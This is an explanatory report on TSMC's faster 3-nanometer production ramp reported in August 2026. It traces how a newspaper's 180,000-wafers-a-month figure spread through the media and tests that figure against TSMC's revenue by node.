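# TSMC's faster 3-nanometer production ramp of August 2026

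## What is a 3-nanometer wafer, and what does a monthly wafer figure count?

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest contract chipmaker. It makes chips that other companies design, including processors for AI data centers and high-end phones. Its 3-nanometer technology has been in volume production since late 2022 and in short supply through 2026. In early August, Taiwanese press and a Wall Street analyst reported that TSMC would start about 180,000 3-nanometer wafers a month by early in the fourth quarter, sooner than the market had expected. A wafer is a silicon disc, 300 millimeters across, on which a factory makes many chips at once. An AI chip leaves for a data center several months after its wafer enters the factory, and there are many losses along the way, so a monthly wafer figure can mean quite different things depending on the stage it measures.

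### TSMC and the foundry model

When TSMC opened in Taiwan's Hsinchu Science Park in 1987, chip companies generally ran their own factories. TSMC only made chips that other companies had designed, a type of business now called a foundry. A chip factory is called a fab, and large sites are built in phases, each of which may count as a separate fab. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC repeats its original promise never to design or sell chips under its own name, which matters to customers because they have to give TSMC their designs. This arrangement allowed the growth of "fabless" companies, which design chips but have no fabs. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm are all TSMC customers.

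In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers, but it attributes 36% of that year's revenue to two of them, which it does not name. High-performance computing (HPC) brought in 58% of revenue and smartphones 29%. TSMC's HPC category includes PCs, tablets and game consoles as well as AI servers, so AI accounts for only part of the 58%.

Chip manufacturing is measured in processed wafers. TSMC reports each technology's sales as a share of "wafer revenue", and 3-nanometer made up 25% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Analysts also measure the company's production capacity in wafers, usually per month.

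### What "3-nanometer" means

A node is a generation of manufacturing technology. TSMC's recent ones are 7-nanometer (N7), 5-nanometer (N5), 3-nanometer (N3) and 2-nanometer (N2), and a smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area. The number is a label rather than a transistor's size in nanometers (billionths of a meter), although ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, still explains it as the size. James's *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*, which draws on TSMC's own conference papers, reports that the spacing from one transistor gate to the next shrank by 6 nanometers between N5 and N3, so the reduction alone is twice the 3 nanometers in the name. TSMC describes its "4-nanometer" process as an enhanced version of N5, with compatible design rules.

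N3 is a family of processes. In 2022 TSMC became the first foundry to put a 3-nanometer FinFET process into high-volume production. (A FinFET is a transistor whose channel stands up from the silicon like a fin, with the gate around three sides of it.) That first version, which the trade press often calls N3B, was expensive. Its finest layers needed extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and some needed two EUV exposures instead of the usual one. AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution* predicted that only a handful of customers would accept the cost and that most of the others would wait for the second version, N3E. For N3E, TSMC went back to single exposures on some layers, which made the process cheaper but slightly less dense.

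The later variants build on N3E. The dates below come from TSMC's annual reports, with those for N3E and N3P in the 2024 report. The figures for the gains are also TSMC's, but those for the first N3 and N3P are taken from AnandTech and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm update*.

| Variant | Start of volume production | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| N3 (N3B) | Late 2022 | 10–15% faster than N5, or 25–30% less power |
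| N3E | Fourth quarter of 2023 | About 20% faster than N5, or over 30% less power; about 1.6 times the logic density |
| N3P | Second half of 2024 | Optical shrink of N3E, about 5% faster |
| N3X | 2025 | Higher clock speeds, 5% faster than N3P |
| N3C | 2026 (planned) | Compact cells and a simpler, cheaper process |
| N3A | No date given; automotive qualification in 2025 | Version of N3E for cars |

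A designer can use the improvement to get higher speed at the same power or lower power at the same speed, but not both in full.

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Kicks Off 3nm Production* lists the logic density of the first N3 as 1.6 times that of N5, and N3E's as 1.7 times, while AnandTech gives 1.7 for the first N3 and 1.6 for N3E. AnandTech's order is more likely to be right, because TSMC's technology page also lists about 1.6 for N3E and because N3E is less dense than the first N3. These figures cover only logic, the circuits that calculate. The memory cells on the same chip (SRAM) are no smaller in N3E than in N5, as James noted. For a chip that is half logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits, Tom's Hardware lists a density gain of only 1.3 times. A chip company that moves an existing design from N5 to N3 therefore saves much less silicon than the logic figure suggests.

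### From bare silicon to a packaged chip

A wafer enters the fab as bare polished silicon and leaves covered with identical rectangles called dies, each of which will be a chip or part of one. The fab builds the circuit in layers, with the transistors at the bottom and the wiring above them. Each layer has its own mask, a plate that carries the pattern, and the wafer goes through much the same steps for each mask. EmbeddedRelated, a site for electronics engineers, describes these steps in an article on fab timing.

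Machines first clean and polish the surface. In deposition, a tool lays down a thin film of metal or insulator; at other stages, an implanter drives in atoms that change how the silicon conducts. Another tool then spreads a light-sensitive coating, the photoresist. In lithography, a scanner projects the mask's pattern onto the coating, which hardens in some places and washes away in others. Etching removes material wherever the coating has gone, and a further step strips off the remaining coating. Often the wafer also goes through a furnace. Finally, an inspection tool checks that the layer is within tolerance, and the wafer waits for the next mask. The order varies from layer to layer, and an advanced wafer can need up to 1,400 steps.

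After the last layer is added, fine probes touch the contact pads of every die, and a database records which dies work. The share that work is the yield. It falls sharply as dies get larger, because a single defect can ruin a whole die and a larger die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, with defects scattered at random, the yield is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the area of the die in square centimeters. With one defect for every ten square centimeters, a die of one square centimeter, about the size of a phone processor, yields around 90%, and a die of eight square centimeters, closer to the size of a large AI processor, yields around 45%. Designers recover some of the loss by adding spare circuits and switching off faulty ones. TSMC gives no percentage for its 3-nanometer yields, but says that N3P's is comparable to N3E's.

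A saw then cuts the wafer into dies, and the good ones go on to packaging, which gives each die its housing and outside connections. For an AI accelerator, a chip built for AI calculations, packaging is a major production stage of its own. TSMC's main method is CoWoS, short for chip on wafer on substrate. TSMC describes it as joining several processor dies and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in one unit, on a base of very fine wiring that passes data quickly between them. HBM consists of memory chips piled on top of one another and comes from separate memory manufacturers. Some HBM stacks also use 3-nanometer wafers, since TSMC counts the base die, the bottom layer of the stack, among the node's products. An accelerator cannot ship until all its parts are available, so a good processor die without memory to go with it stays in storage, in what the industry calls a die bank.

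An average wafer spends about 12 weeks in the fab and an advanced one 14 to 20 weeks, according to February 2021 figures from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chipmakers, quoted by EmbeddedRelated. Assembly, test and packaging add up to 6 weeks by the same figures, while ECIA allows 4 to 8 weeks. These are general industry figures, not specific to N3 or CoWoS. A rough calculation gives a similar fab time for an advanced wafer. Robert Leachman of the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2017 that an average fab takes 1 to 1.5 days for each mask layer and that a 7-nanometer chip would have 80 to 85 layers. Eighty layers at 1.5 days each would take 120 days, or about 17 weeks.

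For most of that time the wafer is waiting for a machine. Queues grow longer as the machines approach full use. A fab could shorten the wait by starting fewer wafers, but equipment this expensive has to stay busy.

By the association's figures for advanced chips, a wafer that enters a 3-nanometer fab on October 1, 2026, leaves it between early January and mid-February 2027. With six weeks for packaging and testing, the finished chip is ready between mid-February and the beginning of April, and it still has to be installed in a server. An increase in wafer starts in the fourth quarter of 2026 therefore raises the output of AI chips in the first half of 2027.

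Because each wafer takes months to process, a fab also always holds a large stock of unfinished wafers. The size of that stock equals the number of wafers started each month multiplied by the number of months each one takes, so a line that starts 100,000 wafers a month and takes four months to process each one holds about 400,000. When starts increase, the stock grows before deliveries do. TSMC's inventory fits this pattern. It rose by 6 days to 80 days in the first quarter of 2026, which the company attributed to the ramp of 2-nanometer production (the climb from first volume output to the planned level) and to strong demand for 3-nanometer.

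### Capacity, starts, shipments and working chips

"Production of 100,000 wafers a month" can refer to several quantities. Installed capacity is the number of wafers a set of fabs could process in a month with the tools in place. Even the company can only estimate it, because it depends on what the fabs are making, and products with more mask layers occupy the same machines for longer. Wafer starts are the wafers that enter production in the month. Wafers shipped are finished wafers, and they reflect the starts of several months before. Working chips, the only output that can go into a server, are those left after yield losses and packaging.

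An invented example shows how much the four can differ. Suppose an expanding group of fabs started 60,000 wafers in April, 70,000 in June and 90,000 in October, by which time it had tools for 100,000 a month. A wafer takes four months in the fab and two more in packaging and test. Each wafer holds 60 large dies, 70% of which work, and an accelerator needs two working dies. For simplicity, no wafer breaks and no finished die waits for memory.

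| Quantity in October | Where it comes from | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | Tools in place | 100,000 wafers |
| Wafer starts | Wafers entering in October | 90,000 wafers |
| Wafers shipped | Wafers that entered in June | 70,000 wafers |
| Working chips | Wafers that entered in April: 60,000 × 60 × 0.70 ÷ 2 | 1,260,000 accelerators |

Multiplying the capacity figure by 42 good dies per wafer gives 2.1 million accelerators for October, which is two-thirds too many. The error is largest during a fast expansion, which is also when wafer figures make the news. It shrinks once production stops growing, because April and October starts are then the same. Output also depends on yield. If yield rose from 70% to 77%, the fabs would produce a tenth more good chips from the same number of wafers.

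TSMC's totals for 2025 also show a gap between capacity and shipments. Its fabs had capacity for more than 17 million 12-inch (300-millimeter) equivalent wafers that year, with smaller wafers converted by area, and it shipped about 15.0 million, or at most 88% of capacity. That ratio can't be applied to N3 because the total includes old fabs that process 6-inch and 8-inch wafers, where demand has been much weaker than at the leading edge.

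Press accounts of 3-nanometer production seldom distinguish wafer starts from capacity. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026), which covers the August news, calls the 180,000 figure "monthly wafer starts" in the headline and "wafers per month" in the text. It puts starts in the first half of 2026 at nearly 150,000 a month. Yet in June, *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026) had already reported monthly production of 175,000 "units". One figure may be capacity and the other starts, or the two may come from different sources. The choice of baseline changes the size of the expansion, since a rise to 180,000 is about 20% from 150,000 but only about 3% from 175,000.

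## What was reported in August 2026, and on whose word?

The figure of 180,000 wafers a month comes from Economic Daily News, a business newspaper in Taiwan, which cited unnamed sources. TrendForce summarized the article in English on August 3, 2026. Over the following week, the same number appeared in Chinese and Korean media, in a note from the US investment firm Wedbush and on engineering sites, sometimes with a stronger claim.

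### The article and its retellings

According to the newspaper's sources, TSMC could reach 180,000 3-nanometer wafers a month by early in the fourth quarter, up from nearly 150,000 in the first half of the year. They put 2-nanometer starts at 50,000 to 60,000 a month in the first half and expected more than 80,000 by early in the fourth quarter. Together, the two nodes would exceed 260,000 wafers a month, a figure headlines also picked up, compared with roughly 200,000 to 210,000 in the first half. The sources linked the faster 3-nanometer expansion to strong orders from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, but TrendForce's summary doesn't include the size of any of those orders.

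TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) describes the newspaper's informants as "supply chain sources", which in the chip industry usually means companies that sell TSMC equipment, materials or services. Such a company knows its own deliveries and may know when TSMC wants the next ones, but it has to estimate the total number of wafers from its own share of the business. Even a good estimate of this kind can be off by ten or twenty thousand wafers a month.

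The August 3 TrendForce item is a summary of other media's reports by the company's news desk, which operates separately from its research team. It does not show that TrendForce's researchers had reached the same number. The company is best known for market research and publishes its own estimates, so its name lends the figure more authority than it should.

A second newspaper, the Korean business daily Herald Economy, carried the story on August 6. *TSMC, 올해 4분기 3나노 생산량 18만장 예상…엔비디아 등 주문 수요 영향* (김, 2026) cites China Times and other Taiwanese media, which again relied on unnamed sources. It gives the same 180,000, the same two to three months, the same three customers and the same range for 2-nanometer production in the first half, which suggests a shared origin. Its combined total for the two nodes at the end of the year is 250,000 wafers a month, but its separate figures, 180,000 and 100,000,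 add up to 280,000.

Wedbush appears at first to be an independent check, since analysts at investment firms often talk to suppliers themselves. 东方财富网's *台积电3纳米制程产能有望加速 Q4或可冲击18万片* (2026), a brief that the Chinese finance portal Eastmoney took from the newspaper STAR Market Daily, summarizes the firm's analysis. The technology site TMTPost (钛媒体) published *台积电3纳米制程产能有望加速，Q4或可冲击18万片* two minutes later in almost the same words, so the two briefs count as one account. They report that Wedbush expects 180,000 3-nanometer wafer starts a month by early in the fourth quarter, two to three months sooner than earlier expectations. Wedbush puts 2-nanometer starts at 50,000 to 60,000 a month in the first half, more than 80,000 by early in the fourth quarter and nearly 100,000 by the end of the year.

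All of those numbers had appeared in TrendForce's summary three days earlier. An analyst with separate sources would probably have reached at least one different figure or a wider range. The briefs attribute the explanation about customer orders to "people familiar with the matter" and mention no supplier checks, model or conversation with TSMC. Matt Bryson, the Wedbush analyst, may have done more work than the briefs show, but based on the briefs alone, Economic Daily News and Wedbush count as one source for the 180,000 figure.

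By the end of the week, the repeated report was being presented as confirmed. Design & Reuse's *TSMC Accelerates 3nm Output Months Early; 1.4nm Factory Beats Schedule*, which reprints the opening of an article from the news site TechTimes, says Bryson and "industry tracker TrendForce" confirmed the acceleration. The word "confirmed" links to TrendForce's August 3 press summary, which relays the Economic Daily News story.

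### Ahead of whose schedule?

TrendForce wrote that TSMC would reach 180,000 wafers "two to three months ahead of market expectations". Those are the expectations of analysts, investors and the press, so TSMC can beat them without changing its own plans if these outsiders guessed too low or too late.

Later reports gradually came to attribute that expectation to TSMC itself. On August 4, EETOP's *流片数量高出3倍！2nm 比 3nm 更卷* (2026), from a Chinese site for chip engineers, reported that TSMC was on course to beat an "original plan" for the fourth quarter. A day later, TechNode called 180,000 wafers TSMC's own "year-end target", which it might reach "as early as the fourth quarter". That version leaves out most of the reported speed-up, because the year ends in the fourth quarter. The Wedbush briefs mention earlier expectations without saying whose they were. The TechTimes article compares the ramp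 with TSMC's "original schedule" and presents the company as running months ahead of it. None of these accounts quotes a TSMC schedule for 180,000 wafers.

EETOP also presented the 180,000 figure as new, when the news in August was the earlier date. It contrasted the figure with an earlier report that capacity would peak at 175,000, and said the higher target had forced TSMC to draw up expansion plans quickly. But Economic Daily News had already forecast in the spring that TSMC's Taiwanese 3-nanometer fabs would reach 180,000 by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce's April 27 summary, *TSMC 3nm Monthly Capacity May Hit 180K Wafers by 2026* (2026). Two to three months before the end of December is between the end of September and the end of October, which fits "early in the fourth quarter" well. The "market expectation" in August was therefore most likely the newspaper's own April forecast,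 or a consensus that had formed around it.

### What TSMC itself has said

TSMC has confirmed that it is expanding 3-nanometer production and some of the ways it is doing so. In April, CNA's *TSMC expanding 3nm capacity in Taiwan, U.S., Japan* (2026) reported that TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, had told investors the company would expand 3-nanometer production in all three places. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* quotes Wei on a new fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, and adds that TSMC is refitting 5-nanometer tools for 3-nanometer work. Press accounts of the August story mention the same projects, so an article can report TSMC's announcements accurately while relying on an unnamed source for its headline number.

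TSMC's public figures measure different things from the monthly estimates. When the company marked the start of 3-nanometer volume production on December 29, 2022, its release *台積公司舉辦 3奈米量產暨擴廠典禮 締造先進製程重要里程碑* (2022) described Fab 18, the Tainan site, by floor area and investment. Each of the site's eight phases has a clean room of 58,000 square meters, twice the size of one in a standard logic fab, and TSMC put the total investment at more than NT$1.86 trillion. These figures can't be converted into a number of 3-nanometer wafers, because the site also makes 5-nanometer chips and the release doesn't divide the space between them. TSMC's annual capacity total and revenue shares don't give a monthly figure for the node either.

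All the monthly 3-nanometer figures in the table below come from the press, not TSMC. *AI需求催化台积电加速扩产，2纳米月产能年底冲刺12万片* (董) notes that the company has a policy of not commenting on customers or market rumors. Its silence on the 180,000 figure is therefore not evidence for or against it.

### The earlier estimates

Estimates of 3-nanometer output were published before production began. MacRumors (2021) passed on a forecast of 55,000 wafers a month for 2022 and 105,000 for 2023, based on a commitment from Apple. In September 2023, TechNode (2023) relayed a Chinese report that output was about 65,000 wafers a month and might fall in the fourth quarter because Apple had cut its orders. In late 2025, *TSMC's 3nm Process Has Entered 'Golden Period Of Mass Production'* (Sohail, 2025) gave an estimate of up to 160,000 by year-end.

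| Published | Figure refers to | Wafers a month | Described as | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 2022 | 55,000 | Capacity | MacRumors |
| March 2021 | 2023 | 105,000 | Output | MacRumors |
| September 2023 | September 2023 | About 65,000 | Output | TechNode |
| September 2023 | Fourth quarter of 2023 | 50,000–60,000, cut from 80,000–100,000 | Production | TechNode |
| November 2025 | End of 2025 | 160,000 | Production | Sohail |
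| April 2026 | End of 2025 | 120,000–130,000 | Output | TrendForce, from Economic Daily News |
| April 2026 | End of 2026 | 180,000, raised from 150,000 | Capacity | TrendForce, from Economic Daily News |
| June 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | 160,000–175,000 | Capacity | Sohail, from Commercial Times |
| August 2026 | First half of 2026 | Nearly 150,000 | Wafer starts | TrendForce, from Economic Daily News |
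| August 2026 | Early fourth quarter of 2026 | 180,000 | Wafer starts | TrendForce, from Economic Daily News |

The two figures for the middle of 2026, 160,000 to 175,000 and "nearly 150,000", are hard to reconcile.

Differences in which fabs are counted explain little of the gap. The April forecast covers only fabs in Taiwan, while the June and August figures don't specify which fabs they include. But the Arizona fab that will make 3-nanometer chips is due to start volume production in the second half of 2027, and the one in Kumamoto, Japan, in 2028. Until then, the Taiwanese and worldwide totals should be nearly the same. The June and August figures could also cover only part of Taiwan's production. TechNode calls Fab 18 the "primary" base for 3-nanometer production, so some work may happen elsewhere in Taiwan, and in September 董 tied a figure of nearly 180,000 to the Tainan site alone.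 However, no source attributes anything close to the missing 10,000 to 25,000 wafers to a second Taiwanese site.

Part of the difference may arise because the June articles describe capacity, while the August article describes wafer starts. Starting 150,000 wafers with capacity for 160,000 to 175,000 would mean using 86% to 94% of it. That is common for an ordinary fab, but customers were short of 3-nanometer wafers at the time, so TSMC had good reason to run its tools at full capacity. New equipment needs weeks of adjustment and test runs before it can process customers' wafers, so some of the gap could come from tools that were installed but not yet in full use.

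Timing could explain the difference more neatly. If monthly starts rose evenly from 125,000 at the end of December, the middle of the newspaper's range, to 175,000 at the end of June, they would have averaged 150,000 over the half. One figure could then be the average and the other the level at the end. But TrendForce describes TSMC as increasing its starts "to nearly 150,000" in the first half, which sounds like a level rather than an average.

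The two newspapers may also have different sources. Economic Daily News's figures rise from 120,000–130,000 at the end of 2025 to nearly 150,000 in the first half of 2026 and 180,000 in the autumn. Sohail's November 2025 article, like the one in June, drew on Commercial Times, whose figures start higher, at 160,000 for the end of 2025, and then hardly change. Each series makes sense by itself, but combining them is misleading, as when EETOP took its starting point of 175,000 from one and its end point of 180,000 from the other. The safest comparison for the August claim is with earlier figures from the newspaper that made it, which give a rise of about 20%.

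That comparison makes the claim more demanding. In the Economic Daily News series, TSMC's monthly wafer figure rose by about 25,000 over the first half of 2026, or some 4,000 each month. To get from 150,000 at the end of June to 180,000 at the beginning of October, it would have to rise by 10,000 each month, more than twice as fast.

These forecasts have changed a lot in the past, which is a reason for caution. The 2021 forecast for 2023 was almost double the 50,000 to 60,000 that press sources later expected for the last quarter of that year. In 2026, by contrast, the forecast for the end of the year rose by a fifth. Neither case proves much about accuracy, since the later figure is also an unconfirmed estimate, but both show how much the forecasts can change when a large customer changes its orders.

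### What two or three months are worth

Reaching 180,000 wafers a month early adds fewer wafers than readers might expect from the headline. Suppose TSMC starts 3-nanometer wafers at a rate of 150,000 a month at the beginning of July, and the rate then rises in a straight line. On the slower path, it reaches 180,000 at the end of December, so TSMC averages 165,000 a month and starts 990,000 wafers over the six months. On the faster path, it reaches 180,000 at the beginning of October and stays there. TSMC then starts 495,000 wafers in the first three months and 540,000 in the next three, for a total of 1,035,000. The faster path adds 45,000 wafers, or 4.5% of the half-year's output on the slower path.

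For two straight-line ramps between the same levels, the arithmetic reduces to

extra wafers = ½ × rise in monthly starts × months gained

or ½ × 30,000 × 3 = 45,000. The gain is temporary. At the end of September the faster path is 15,000 wafers a month ahead, and by the end of December the two have met again. These are wafer starts, too, so the extra wafers leave the fab some three to five months later.

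The result depends heavily on the starting level, which is exactly what the newspapers disagree about.

| Starts a month in early July | Months gained | Extra wafers, July–December | Gain over the slower path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 3 | 45,000 | 4.5% |
| 150,000 | 2 | 30,000 | 3.0% |
| 160,000 | 3 | 30,000 | 2.9% |
| 175,000 | 3 | 7,500 | 0.7% |

The straight-line increase is also an assumption. If TSMC would otherwise have stayed at 150,000 until the last days of December and then jumped to 180,000, the slower path would have produced only 900,000 wafers, and the faster one would add 135,000, or 15%. That is an extreme case, because a fab normally brings in new tools in batches over many months. The calculation also assumes that TSMC uses all the capacity it adds and that the faster expansion does not shift output from early 2027 into 2026.

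The forecast that Economic Daily News published in April mattered much more. It raised the expected level at the end of 2026 from 150,000 to 180,000 wafers a month. If TSMC holds the higher level through 2027, the difference comes to 360,000 wafers that year, eight times the gain from reaching it three months early.

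## Do TSMC's own accounts bear the figure out, and was the target reached?

TSMC publishes its quarterly revenue from 3-nanometer wafers but not the number of wafers. Dividing that revenue by an assumed price per wafer gives a rough count that doesn't rely on supply-chain sources. For the second quarter of 2026, the count is about 150,000 to 170,000 wafers a month, close to the press estimates for the first half of the year. It depends on the assumed price, though, and it can't be used to test the 180,000 forecast for October, because TSMC sells wafers months after starting them.

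### Revenue by node

First-quarter revenue was $35.90 billion, according to the TSMC release reprinted in StorageNewsletter's *TSMC* (2026). Chief financial officer Wendell Huang told investors in July that revenue rose to $40.2 billion in the second quarter, according to LSEG's transcript, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). 박's *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $46.72 billion, above the company's forecast of $44.6 billion to $45.8 billion. For comparison, the table starts with the last quarter of 2025, when revenue was $33.73 billion (TSMC, 2026).

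| | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $33.73 billion | $35.90 billion | $40.2 billion | $46.72 billion |
| 2-nanometer share of wafer revenue | – | – | 3% | 8% |
| 3-nanometer share | 28% | 25% | 30% | 33% |
| 5-nanometer share | 35% | 36% | 33% | 28% |
| 7-nanometer share | 14% | 13% | 11% | 10% |

In the third quarter, 3-nanometer overtook 5-nanometer as TSMC's largest source of wafer revenue. Analysts cited by Economic Daily News had expected this in the second half of the year, according to a news summary from TrendForce (2026). They had also expected 3-nanometer revenue to exceed NT$400 billion in the third quarter.

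The percentages apply to wafer revenue, which is smaller than total revenue. According to a note in TSMC's *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Three Months Ended March 31, 2026* (2026), wafers brought in NT$968.1 billion of the first quarter's NT$1,134.1 billion, or 85.4%. TSMC lists the rest as "Others". For the second quarter, TSMC (2026) reports NT$1,073.7 billion of NT$1,270.4 billion, or 84.5%. The same notes list 3-nanometer revenue directly, at NT$246.0 billion in the first quarter and NT$320.6 billion in the second. The second-quarter amount was 71% higher than a year earlier.

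If wafers again made up 84.5% of revenue in the third quarter, 3-nanometer brought in about NT$417 billion, so the analysts were right about the revenue. By the same estimate, 3-nanometer accounted for about half of the increase in wafer revenue from the second quarter to the third, and 2-nanometer for more than a third. Revenue from 5-nanometer hardly changed.

### From revenue to wafers

The calculation is short:

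wafers a month = total revenue × wafer share × 3-nanometer share ÷ price per wafer ÷ 3

For the second quarter, with 85% of revenue from wafers and a price of $20,000 each, it works out as follows:

1. $40.2 billion × 0.85 = $34.2 billion of wafer revenue
2. $34.2 billion × 0.30 = $10.25 billion of 3-nanometer revenue
3. $10.25 billion ÷ $20,000 = about 513,000 wafers in the quarter
4. 513,000 ÷ 3 = about 171,000 wafers a month

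At $23,000 a wafer, the result is about 149,000 wafers a month. Using the exact amounts in the accounts instead of rounded percentages lowers the estimates to 169,000 at $20,000 a wafer and 147,000 at $23,000. Leaving out the first step would raise the estimate at $20,000 to 201,000. That mistake is easy to make because press reports often give the 30% without saying what it is a share of.

The revenue and the shares come from TSMC, but the company doesn't disclose what it charges for a 3-nanometer wafer, so both $20,000 and $23,000 are working assumptions. The choice of price affects the estimate far more than any rounding in the accounts, since every extra $1,000 lowers the second-quarter figure by about 8,000 wafers a month.

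Running the calculation backward gives the price per wafer that each press estimate implies. If TSMC sold 150,000 wafers a month in the second quarter, the figure Economic Daily News gave for starts in the first half, it received about $22,500 for each. The Commercial Times range of 160,000 to 175,000 implies a price between $21,100 and $19,300. A difference of $3,200 in the price, which is unknown, would therefore account for the whole disagreement between the two newspapers.

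TSMC's total wafer shipments don't narrow the range. TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025 as the equivalent of 3.96 million 12-inch wafers. If 85% of revenue came from wafers in that quarter too, the average price was about $7,200 per wafer. But that average covers both the newest chips and those from decades-old fabs. At $20,000 each, 3-nanometer wafers would have been about a tenth of the shipments and 28% of the wafer revenue, and a somewhat higher or lower price would fit the totals just as well.

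### The third quarter doesn't fit

The method's results for four consecutive quarters change much faster than the press estimates do. The last column of the table shows when the wafers sold in each quarter probably entered the fab, assuming they took the 14 to 20 weeks that the Semiconductor Industry Association gives for advanced chips. The first and last rows also assume that wafers made up about 85% of revenue.

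| Sold in | 3-nanometer revenue | Wafers a month at $20,000 | Wafers a month at $23,000 | Probably started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $8.0 billion | 134,000 | 116,000 | Mid-May to late September 2025 |
| Q1 2026 | $7.8 billion | 130,000 | 113,000 | Mid-August to late December 2025 |
| Q2 2026 | $10.1 billion | 169,000 | 147,000 | Mid-November 2025 to late March 2026 |
| Q3 2026 | $13.0 billion | 217,000 | 189,000 | Mid-February to late June 2026 |

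TSMC began volume production on its newest node, 2-nanometer, in the fourth quarter of 2025, but revenue from it first appeared in the company's accounts two quarters later, in the second quarter of 2026.

The figure in the last row must be too high if the press estimates are roughly correct. It seems to put TSMC well past 180,000 wafers a month before the fourth quarter began. But most of the wafers sold from July to September had entered the fab in the first half of the year, when Economic Daily News put starts at nearly 150,000 and the highest published capacity figure was 175,000.

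Dollar revenue from 3-nanometer rose by 67% between the first quarter and the third, while the newspaper's wafer figures for the corresponding periods rose by 15% to 25%. If both are correct, TSMC's revenue per wafer rose from about $20,000 to about $29,000. The Commercial Times figures imply a similar increase, from about $16,200 to $24,800. A price rise of around half in six months would very likely have been reported.

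Some of the jump probably comes from the timing of sales. TSMC's inventory rose from 80 days to 87 in the second quarter, which Huang attributed to the 2-nanometer ramp. On the October call, he said it fell to 82 days in the third quarter mainly because the company shipped more wafers (Chinese transcript in 张 (2026), *台积电法说会：Q4营收指引超预期6%，全年增速上调至44%，考虑在美进一步扩产*). If some of those wafers were already in stock when the quarter began, the third-quarter estimate overstates production and the estimates for earlier quarters understate it. TSMC doesn't break its inventory down by node, so the size of this effect is unknown.

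The product mix may also have shifted toward chips that need more layers and probably cost more per wafer. In October C.C. Wei said prices differ by production site and technology, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* (2026). Differences between sites should hardly affect the 2026 figures, because the 3-nanometer fabs in Arizona and Japan haven't opened yet, but they will complicate the same calculation from 2027.

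TrendForce's news article *TSMC August Revenue Tops NT$500B for First Time* (2026) reports the firm's estimate that TSMC's wafer shipments and average selling price both rose in the second quarter. The higher average doesn't show that 3-nanometer wafers became more expensive, because it covers every node and rises whenever expensive wafers make up more of the total, as they did when 2-nanometer sales began.

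The remaining possibility is that the press underestimated output in the first half. Averaging the four quarters reduces much of the timing problem and gives about 162,000 wafers a month at $20,000 each, or 141,000 at $23,000. Most of these wafers entered the fab between May 2025 and June 2026. The Economic Daily News figures suggest an average of very roughly 130,000 starts a month over that period, which would match the accounts at a price of about $25,000 a wafer. The Commercial Times figures suggest roughly 160,000, which would match at about $20,300. A reliable price for a 3-nanometer wafer would therefore help considerably in determining which newspaper was closer, but without one the accounts are compatible with either.

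The accounts give firmer support to the other half of the August story, the strong orders. Some customers pay TSMC in advance to reserve capacity. TSMC held NT$149.7 billion of these payments at the end of March and NT$234.2 billion at the end of June, an increase of 56%. The noncurrent part, which TSMC generally doesn't expect to settle within a year, nearly tripled to NT$92.4 billion. But the total was almost as high in June 2025, at NT$221.9 billion, and TSMC doesn't say which nodes the payments are for.

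### The forecast after August

On September 28, three days before the fourth quarter began, Economic Daily News revisited its August forecast of 180,000 wafers a month by early in that quarter. According to 董's Chinese summary, the article forecast close to 180,000 wafers a month at the Tainan site in the fourth quarter and, in the optimistic case, 200,000 to 210,000 in 2027.

The September forecast is a weaker claim than the one in August. "Close to 180,000" could mean 175,000, although a small amount of production elsewhere in Taiwan might make up the difference. The date is also less exact, because the new wording would fit a level reached at any time in the fourth quarter, including the end of December, which is when the newspaper had forecast in April that production would reach 180,000. The September forecast is consistent with the gain of two to three months but no longer supports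 it.

The September article raised the forecast for 2-nanometer to 120,000 wafers a month by the end of the year, from a market estimate of 90,000 to 100,000, but didn't raise the forecast for 3-nanometer. That doesn't mean the 3-nanometer expansion had slowed, since suppliers' attention may have moved to the newer node.

董 also says 3-nanometer capacity would grow about 25% a year from 2022 to 2027. At that rate capacity would roughly triple in five years, so 200,000 to 210,000 wafers a month in 2027 implies 66,000 to 69,000 in 2022. The 2022 figure makes sense as installed capacity but not as output, because volume production began only in the last days of that year. It is at least close to the output of about 65,000 a month that TechNode reported for September 2023.

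TSMC presented its third-quarter results on October 15. In his prepared remarks, Wei listed new 3-nanometer fabs and their expected production start dates, and said the company was still converting 5-nanometer tools and getting more wafers out of its existing fabs. He didn't give a monthly wafer figure. Asked about supply, he said the gap between supply and demand remained large and he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

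As of those results, there was no confirmation that TSMC had reached 180,000 wafers a month at 3 nanometers. The company hadn't announced it, and the September newspaper figure was still a forecast.

The strong third quarter doesn't fill that gap. Revenue was about $0.9 billion above the top of TSMC's forecast, but an accelerated ramp doesn't explain this, because any extra wafers that TSMC started in August or September were still in the fab when the quarter ended. The monthly revenue reports don't help either, because they don't break revenue down by node. Total revenue in September was NT$511.9 billion, 0.6% less than in August, according to 黃 (2026), in *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*.

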